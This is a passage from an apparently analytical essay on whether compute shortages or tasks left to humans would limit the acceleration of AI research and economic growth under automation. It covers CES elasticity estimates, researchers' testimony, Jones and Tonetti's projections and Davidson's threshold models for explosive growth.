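The split also covers only spending. As Denain and Wu note, experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

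Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share hardly differs from OpenAI's, and MiniMax's may be as low as 12% without its video models.

Developers that publish their records of chip use show the same pattern. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The project used 8.34 million chip-hours, excluding synthetic data, and 82% of them went to experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings. That share was about 50% for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of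 the compute in the first and largest stage and more than 91% in the later stages.

New kinds of models seem to need the most experiments. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of Kyutai's speech model, Moshi. Moshi builds on a fairly standard language model, whose development took about 6.5 times the compute of its final training run. The main speech model was much more novel, and its development took about 40 times the compute of its final run. If automated researchers pursue more unusual ideas than people do, they may need more compute per success.

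### Researchers' accounts of the shortage

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times the chips for experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster". If the output elasticity of compute is constant, this implies a value of log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. Patel called it an elasticity of 0.5, apparently dividing five by ten, but at 0.5 the program would be only 3.2 times as fast. Douglas's guess was offhand, but the elasticity it implies is close to the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill derived from spending.

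The shortage has continued despite large increases in supply. OpenAI's research and development compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yet in September 2025 Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said he could use three times the compute immediately and ten times within about two weeks. He also claimed, in remarks published as *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), that even good researchers can't be productive without more compute than their competitors have.

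In 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called compute the biggest bottleneck, for experiments as well as for larger models. Serving customers takes the same chips, and Hassabis spoke in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* of having to balance it with training. Researchers want more chips even at Nvidia, which designs most of them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group there, told Fortune (2026) that this was his team's main complaint.

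Such complaints are weak evidence about σ. Researchers don't pay for the chips they use, so they will ask for more as long as more would help at all. Good researchers are scarce too. Chen said Meta had tried to hire every one of his direct reports and was willing to spend large sums. Douglas named research taste, the judgment about which ideas to pursue, as a limit alongside compute. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher on the same podcast, said his team was short of engineers.

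Douglas's remarks about Google's workforce are more informative because they concern a large increase in labor with the chips held fixed, which is closer to the question a forecaster faces. Google employed roughly 180,000 people, and Douglas asked why the Gemini program couldn't put many more of the company's software engineers to work on research. He answered that compute and taste limited the program more than engineering did. But he also called adding them a complex organizational problem, and copies of one AI system may be easier to coordinate than thousands of people. Most of the engineers also lacked the taste that Douglas thought scarce, and a good enough AI researcher would have it.

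### What a large compute bill says about σ

A large compute bill shows that compute is valuable at present prices and with the present number of researchers, but not how well a thousand times as much labor could replace compute.

Douglas's guess, for example, fits any of the values of σ below if compute's weight γ changes to match. For each σ, the table gives the γ at which ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, and the speed-up from adding labor while compute stays fixed. The table assumes that research speed is proportional to research effort.

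| σ | γ that fits Douglas's guess | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 199 | none |

If the guess is right, the first tenfold increase in labor should bring only a modest gain unless σ is well above 1. To that extent, the testimony supports the view that compute is the bottleneck. But for a thousandfold increase, it is compatible with either almost no gain or a gain of about 200 times.

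Labor can replace some compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute in Moshi's logs, and more careful work might have avoided part of that. Avoiding all of it would have let the same chips do about 16% more useful work. During one stage of OLMo 3's training, the chips that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate text. Better engineering could recover some of that time, but a laboratory can remove such waste only once.

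The view also gives forecasters a reason to watch the supply of chips. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so a fixed supply of chips is the worst case. By Douglas's guess, tripling compute would make research 2.2 times as fast, a slightly larger speedup than ten times the labor would give at σ = 1. OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its experiment compute grows at a similar rate, a year of new chips would speed up its research about as much as ten times as many researchers would.

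## The view that tasks left to humans will hold growth back

Many growth economists also expect bottlenecks to limit the effects of AI, but they argue that the scarce input is human work instead of chips. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks. Even if AI does most of them at almost no cost, output still depends on the tasks people have to do. Economists call these tasks weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

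The historical record so far supports this view. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, computers and the internet arrived. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times as productive. People still have to do part of the work, such as deciding which matrix to invert, even when a computer does the inversion almost instantly.

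### From O-rings to automated research

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's formula, output is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the tasks, each measured from 0 to 1. A worker who does one task at a quality of 0.5 halves the value of everyone's work, and the others can't make up for it because their own quality can't exceed 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with a car. Some of its parts could withstand 300 miles per hour, but its speed is limited by the parts that couldn't.

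In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010), Charles Jones used weak links to help explain why incomes in the richest countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest. In an early draft, *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007), he argued that a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output sharply if the inputs are complements. Firms also use about half of what the economy produces as inputs, so a problem in one industry spreads to others.

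*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied the idea to automation. In its model, machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and σ between tasks is below 1. Each newly automated task raises machine owners' share of income, but Baumol's cost disease lowers it as machines become abundant. In one simulation, firms automate a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year. People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, and growth settles at a steady rate.

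Research works the same way in the model. If AI takes over a fixed set of research tasks and the stock of machines keeps growing, the human researchers soon limit progress. Technology reaches a higher level but grows no faster in the long run, provided that φ is below 1. If AI keeps taking over more tasks, growth is permanently higher, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

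The limit disappears once no human tasks remain. If machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate, the economy's growth rate keeps rising. If machines do all the research, ideas accumulate according to Ȧ = K × A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas and K is the whole stock of capital. Better ideas raise output, higher output pays for more capital, and more capital produces more ideas. For any φ above 0, income becomes infinite within a finite time. If φ is below 0, automating research alone isn't enough to cause this explosion, but automating both research and goods production is.

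These explosions depend on building more capital, unlike the case in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. They need complete automation only because σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues find that partial automation can be enough at σ = 1. If half the tasks in both goods production and research are automated and φ is 0.5, income explodes when a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%.

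### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation contributed to US growth and then project the process forward. The paper is a preliminary draft whose numbers have changed several times. The March 2026 version combines tasks in a CES function. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. When a firm first switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people.

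Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3. They defend this with estimates of σ between capital and labor: an average of 0.3 from a survey of the literature, 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that are already automated, and they also automate further tasks. The estimates include both responses, so σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates. This supports a value below about 0.5, but not 0.3 in particular. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in slides from January 2026, and the blogger Bayesian Investor cites a later draft that uses 0.2.

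Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. This share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, this increase in computing power should have raised the share. Firms also gave computers many new tasks in these years, which would have raised it further. The decline is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, though not of how far below. The data come from a December 2024 release, too early to include most of the spending on AI data centers.

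Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on automation in each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list 100 or 150 essential tasks per industry that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then to estimate how much of each task machines did in one year of each decade. It estimated that machines did, on average, 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

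Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to calculate how productivity would have grown if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at their historical rates. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labor used, actually grew by 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They find that without new automation, at least 87% of this growth would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered.

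The exact percentage is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. But ChatGPT's estimates matter even more than σ. In the main calculation, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this minimum drops to 0.1 points, which removes the evidence that automation drove growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

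### What free work on some tasks would add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the same ceiling as in the two-input CES function, with 1 − s in place of γ. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, the gain would be just under 20% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Conversable Economist reports that in Charles Jones's latest article, replacing half of all inputs produces a gain of 19%, which corresponds to σ = 0.2.

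Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, examines research itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Jones and Tonetti, he also uses cost shares and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

The formula above assumes that everyone stays in their old job. That is too pessimistic for a laboratory, where researchers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. If AI frees 80% of researchers' time and all of it goes to the other tasks, each of those tasks gets five times as much of their time as before. Moving researchers this way raises the exponent in the formula from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). The table shows the factor by which effective research labor would grow in each case.

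| Share of researchers' time that AI frees | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Real laboratories fall somewhere in between. An engineer who no longer has to write code may not be good at deciding which experiments to run, and Sholto Douglas thought most of Google's engineers weren't. The table also covers only labor, so a shortage of compute could still keep the extra labor from speeding up research.

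### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fixed share of output pays for research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks. Ideas quickly get harder to find in this model, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so r is only a third. But machine productivity doubles about four times for each doubling of ideas, and so about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This is within the range of published estimates for AI software, so low returns to research don't explain why the projected growth is slow.

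In the first projection, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

In the second scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and firms automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Charles Jones raised the growth rate for 2040 to 13% in slides he presented in May 2026.

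In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and put income in 2060 at 19% above the old trend. Lowering σ to 0.3 in a later draft helped bring this down to 13%. The long-run forecast changed much more. With σ at 0.5, growth eventually explodes even if automation keeps its historical pace, while at 0.3 it levels off at 19% a year. The forecasts for the next few decades are similar because Jones and Tonetti fit their other parameters to the same history each time. If σ is higher, machines must have improved faster to account for that history.

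The pace of automation makes a much larger difference over the period that forecasters consider. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarizes a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti expected any growth explosion to be delayed by 75 years. In their March projection, which uses the computer industry's pace of automation, the delay is about 35 years.

### Objections to fitting the future to the past

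Past automation may have been slow because each machine could do only a few tasks. A combine harvester cannot paint cars, so engineers had to automate each kind of work separately. A general-purpose AI could take over many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed the threshold from specialized to general-purpose about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human at general labor by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. If so, the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy, and it would no longer matter how much a shortage of human labor limits output.

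Charles Jones, by contrast, gives two examples of jobs that have been slow to automate. Self-driving cars did well in a US government race in 2005, but more than 20 years later they are replacing drivers only gradually. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. Both cases show how long the last tasks in a job can take to automate, but they began with narrow AI systems, and general-purpose AI may not follow the same pattern. The forecast of capable robots by 2030 assumes that AI will advance as quickly at physical work as it has at mental work.

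Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to other parts of the model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. It also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti's machines can already represent such workers, since anything that does a task without people counts as capital, but Coey's version would let their number grow separately from that of tractors and factories. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

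The second projection only partly answers these objections, because its rate of automation, though faster than the first's, is still based on the past. If AI took over half of the remaining tasks within five years, the rate of automation would be about 14% a year. That is more than three times the average Jones and Tonetti found for the computer industry, which automated fastest in their data. We can't tell whether AI will automate tasks that fast from seventy years of data on earlier technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets.

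### From GDP to AI progress

Slow GDP growth is compatible with fast progress in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, about ten times the rate for private business as a whole since 1950. Computers improved this quickly even though weak links elsewhere in the economy limited how much this progress added to national income. A forecaster can therefore predict economic growth of 2.5% in 2075 and still expect AI to advance very quickly in the next few years.

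Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. AI research needs none of these directly, because nearly all of it happens on computers, but it does depend on electricians and construction workers for data centers and power plants. Tasks left to humans in the wider economy could therefore slow AI progress by limiting the supply of compute, even if AI did all the research.

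Their σ of 0.3 describes substitution between tasks across a whole economy, so it doesn't carry over to research labor and compute. If σ were also 0.3 there, and compute's weight γ were 0.67, as Ho and Whitfill guess, unlimited AI labor would speed up research on fixed chips by only about a fifth. A laboratory could refute this estimate fairly soon by getting a larger speed-up from AI labor with compute held constant, which would mean that σ is higher or γ lower.

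The argument does apply to research tasks that AI can't yet do, as in Tadepalli's model. Automating the last of these tasks matters most. At σ = 0.3, if researchers can all move to the remaining work, freeing 80% of their time makes effective labor 10 times as large, and freeing 95% makes it 72 times as large. So progress could look modest while AI takes over most of the work in a laboratory, then speed up sharply as it takes over the rest.

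## The view that compute limits bind only late

Even if research labor and compute are complements, research could accelerate enormously on fixed chips if σ is only slightly below 1, because the ceiling on the acceleration would then be very high. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, which partly responds to Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing. Davidson calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software-driven explosion, but thinks there is a good chance that it would slow the acceleration only in its late stages.

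Davidson begins with estimates of σ from the wider economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With γ = 0.5, these estimates imply that unlimited research labor on today's chips would make AI software improve 2 to 100 times as fast as it does now.

### The argument from implausible ceilings

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on imagining trillions of superintelligent researchers at work in today's laboratories, and on asking AI researchers what so much labor could do. The superintelligent researchers could come up with better ideas, design better experiments, stop them as soon as the result is clear, run smaller ones and tune every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from tuning every process, and it has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment. An elasticity measured in manufacturing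 could therefore be too low for AI research.

With γ = 0.5, the ceiling formula gives a ceiling above 10 only if σ exceeds 0.77, and above 30 only if σ exceeds 0.83. Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, higher than most of the economic estimates. Forethought's earlier work assumed σ = 1, which Davidson now considers probably a bit too high.

The σ implied by a given ceiling depends on γ. With Ho and Whitfill's γ of 0.67, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only about 7, which Davidson would call implausible. Someone who trusts the intuition about ceilings should then raise σ to at least 0.85 for a ceiling of 10, or 0.89 for a ceiling of 30, while someone who trusts the economic estimates should accept the lower ceiling. Davidson grants that a sceptic could do so. There is no direct evidence yet to decide between them, because nobody has seen a laboratory with a thousand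 times its usual research labor and the same chips.

### Better researchers and cheaper experiments

The economic estimates also rest on a roughly twofold range of input ratios. As Davidson notes, nobody has tested the CES function over the several orders of magnitude that a forecast of automated research needs. This is a reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't suggest that they are too low. Davidson's reason for thinking they may be too low is that estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ.

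The estimates also measure what happens when firms add workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. To show how much skill matters, Davidson cites a survey from *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researchers and one where everyone was as good as the median. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. When respondents considered only the choice of experiments, the figure was 3.25.

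A factor of 6.25 is above the ceiling of 5 implied by σ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, and reaching it wouldn't require researchers better than today's best. But real companies already employ those researchers alongside the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate that raising everyone to the top level would speed up present research only 2.5 times, which is below the ceiling. Guesses from eight friends are also weak evidence for any particular number.

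Greater skill may still affect progress differently from added labor. A researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from each one, so the same chips produce more progress. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the fastest accelerations depend on this effect, because further automation of coding helps less as experiment compute runs short. Trammell also distinguishes making AI researchers smarter from adding more of them. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr.

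Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This would remove the ceiling altogether, but the argument fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Davidson also points out that labor could in principle replace compute completely, since enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers also run on chips, so this would take far more compute than running the experiment itself.

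### How soon the limit would matter

According to Davidson, it makes little difference whether σ is 0.83 or 1 when total research labor is 10 to 1,000 times what humans contribute, but the difference becomes large at around 100,000 times. The table gives the speed-ups from the CES function with compute fixed.

| σ | γ | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Labor ×100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
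| 0.83 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 45 | none |

With γ = 0.5, the speed-ups already differ threefold at a thousand times the labor, so "little difference" understates the gap. Research could also move past the early range quickly. Davidson and Houlden's scenario starts with 900 times the labor, before they allow for duplicated work. If efficiency then rose a hundredfold, the same chips could supply 90,000 times the original labor, and σ would matter a great deal.

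Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an explosion would fit at least five years of AI progress at that rate into one year.

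The lower end of Davidson's range for σ doesn't fit this outcome well. Suppose efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, λ is 1, and r is 2.4, the equivalent of Forethought's median. At σ = 0.83 and γ = 0.5, even unlimited labor from the first day would raise efficiency only about 700-fold within the year, which is six years of software progress at the old pace but less than three orders of magnitude. At σ = 1, a hundredfold jump in labor would raise efficiency by more than five orders of magnitude in about eight months, because better algorithms keep adding labor and r stays constant in this calculation. To get that far at σ = 0.83, r would have to be about 6, or experiments would have to need less compute as algorithms improved.

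### What researchers expect from abundant labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine the 900-fold increase in labor that Davidson and Houlden later used, with compute still growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They estimated that overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it is now. Davidson and Houlden's speed-ups of 10 and 28 come from the same five people, so they aren't separate evidence.

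The five researchers disagreed about the measures Davidson relies on. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15%, while two others thought they would at least double its speed. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI researchers could gain a lot by picking more of those.

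These answers cover overall progress, about half of which comes from software, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double them to get the speed-up in software alone. The doubled answers range from 3 to 40. With 900 times the labor and γ = 0.5, a speed-up of 3 implies a σ of about 0.6, far below Davidson's range, while a speed-up of 40 is more than σ = 1 would allow. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and believe they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

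Multiplying guesses about separate improvements tends to give a much higher figure than guessing the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried both for AI researchers as good as the best human, 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast. They allowed a factor of 1.5 to 3 for debugging experiments and stopping them early, another 1.5 to 3 for running smaller experiments, and further factors for other improvements. The product was 417, which they rejected as too high. They settled on 25 because two other methods that drew on surveys gave 24 and 26. A list of what abundant labor could do, like Davidson's, can make a high ceiling seem more certain than it is.

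One of the polls they used shows that a low σ can go together with a high ceiling. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their work would go with more or less compute. The median estimates were 1.18 times the present speed with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times with a tenth of it. A CES function with σ = 0.63 and γ = 0.12 fits both estimates and has a ceiling of almost 40 times the present speed. Losing compute changes the speed more than gaining it does, as one would expect of complements, but compute has so little weight in the function that labor can grow a great deal before the shortage matters.

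The fit can't be applied to safety researchers because they probably use less compute than people who train the largest models. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that frontier research would run at 40% of its present speed with a tenth of the compute.

### Whether labor and compute are in balance now

All these ceilings are multiples of the current pace, so they depend on whether labor or compute is scarcer today. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note objected that Davidson and Epoch AI had assumed the two were in balance. The commenter argued that this would be an astonishing coincidence, because compute has grown much faster than labor.

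The commenter imagined a world with today's chips and only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal human speed. With σ at about 0.7, Bob would calculate that billions of superintelligences could make research only about four times as fast. But ordinary laboratories already outpace Bob by much more than that.

Davidson replied that today's laboratories are clearly short of both inputs, since they pay the best researchers very high salaries and those researchers want more compute. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob couldn't use the ones already there. The formula can express this difference through γ. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 5 if γ is 0.5, but more than 200 if γ is 0.1. Davidson's reply is a good reason to think γ isn't close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't establish 0.5, which Davidson defends only as roughly right. Another commenter objected that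 salaries weren't that high compared with spending on compute.

The first commenter also argued that over the past 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and human labor on frontier research by three or four. If σ were low, labor should have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips would hardly help. Davidson found this compelling and became more confident that σ is above 0.83. The argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which Davidson guesses has fallen slightly over the past decade.

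*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, presents a similar thought experiment about three companies with the same total compute. The normal one has 4,000 employees and a year to work. The slow one has 800 employees, none better than today's median, and a week. The automated one has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow one. By symmetry, the automated company should progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and his best guess is 20 times.

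The symmetry holds only if σ is 1. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a 250-fold cut in labor slows research 16-fold, and a 250-fold increase speeds it up 16-fold. At σ = 0.7, the cut slows research about 60-fold, but the increase speeds it up only 4-fold. The slow company would do badly at either value of σ, so one can agree with Greenblatt about it without accepting that automation would bring a large gain.

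Greenblatt anticipates this with the example of wheat. A farmer with the right amount of water for the land would lose most of the crop with a hundredth as much, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is in the farmer's position, because compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and both compute and research labor still matter. But compute also became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, so laboratories would have bought more of it per researcher even if compute and labor were complements.

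Laboratories' spending is more informative about σ. If σ were well below 1, compute's share of research budgets should have shrunk as compute got cheaper, and the commenter on Davidson's note thought it clearly hadn't. Davidson answered that spending on compute would also rise if useful experiments had to grow with the largest models, because a laboratory would need many more chips each year to run the same number of experiments.

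## The view that fast automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Some economists accept that tasks are complements but still think growth could become explosive, because a task limits growth only while people have to do it. As AI labor becomes abundant, the remaining human tasks hold output back more and more, but AI may also take over those tasks. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on which happens faster.

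Suppose AI does a share a of research tasks and all L human researchers move to the rest. Effective research labor then can't exceed L/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)), however abundant AI labor becomes, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Halving the share of tasks left to people raises this limit 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, fourfold at σ = 0.5 and 5.9-fold at σ = 0.61. If that share keeps halving, the limit keeps rising, even though the share never reaches zero.

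In the simulation by Aghion, Jones and Jones, firms automate a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year, so the limit rises at a constant rate and growth settles at a steady rate. Growth can keep accelerating only if automation accelerates too.

### A threshold for the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where AI can do some of the work in producing goods and services and in three kinds of research. Growth becomes explosive if

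f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector: goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding sector, and α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital.

The left side is the further percentage increase in AI labor that results from 1% more AI labor. If σ is 1, 1% more AI labor raises the effort in a sector by f percent. In software research, this improves software by f_S·r_S percent, so the same chips can run AI workers in numbers larger by that percentage. In hardware research, it gives f_H·r_H percent more computing power for the same money. In goods and services, output rises by f_Y percent, and part of it pays for more chips. General research raises productivity everywhere by f_A·r_A percent, and dividing by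 1−α adds the gain from investing the extra output in ordinary capital. If the total is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues estimate from past data that the returns are about 1 in software, 5 in hardware and 0.32 in general research. If workers receive about two-thirds of national income, the last term is about 0.5 × f_A. When AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the sum is about 7.5 times that share, so growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks. If AI automated only hardware research, it would need to do 20% of the tasks there. Automating only software research would barely reach the threshold even if AI did all of it, so the result in that case depends on whether returns in software are slightly above or below 1.

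In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The sum is then about 1.3, and output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that a sum only slightly above 1 could instead take many decades to produce infinite output. Growth would still rise well before the threshold of 1, since automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The hardware term, though large, also takes effect slowly, because better chip designs help only after factories have made the chips.

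### How fast automation has to be

These thresholds all assume σ = 1, which rules out bottlenecks. If σ is below 1, the output elasticity of AI labor falls as AI labor grows, so f overstates the feedback. Suppose AI labor starts with an output elasticity of 13% in every sector, which puts the sum at 1. At σ = 0.5, if AI takes over no further tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labor cuts the elasticity to 1.5% and the sum to 0.11, which nearly stops the feedback.

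Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The required speed follows from the limit on effective labor, which rises by 1/(1−σ) percent when the share of tasks left to people falls by 1%. To match the σ = 1 case, effort has to rise by f percent for each 1% increase in AI labor, so the share of tasks left to people must fall by at least (1−σ)·f percent.

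With f = 13% and σ = 0.5, AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 13% to 25% as AI labor grows tenfold, and to 36% as it grows a hundredfold. At σ = 0.3, the shares would have to reach 29% and 43%. If people can't move to the remaining tasks, the human share of tasks would have to shrink 1/σ times as fast.

But AI labor can grow tenfold very quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. If AI labor grew only that fast, people's share of tasks would have to shrink by about 10% a year to outrun the bottlenecks at σ = 0.3. The past rates that Jones and Tonetti estimated, about 1.7% a year in private business and 4% in the computer industry, would be too slow. In an explosion, AI labor would grow ever faster, so the required rate of automation would also rise.

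Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility". It doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Tadepalli has made the best attempt to find out whether it will be for AI research.

### Two requirements for AI research

Tadepalli models AI research alone, with human staff and chips held fixed. Many earlier models measure research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

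If the laboratory allocates people and chips as well as possible, effective research labor is

R = [a^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1−a)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is human labor, X is AI labor measured in human researchers, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ as before. This is a CES function whose weights shift from people to AI as a rises. The formula holds until a reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, AI labor is spread over so many tasks that people help with the automated ones too, and R equals L + X.

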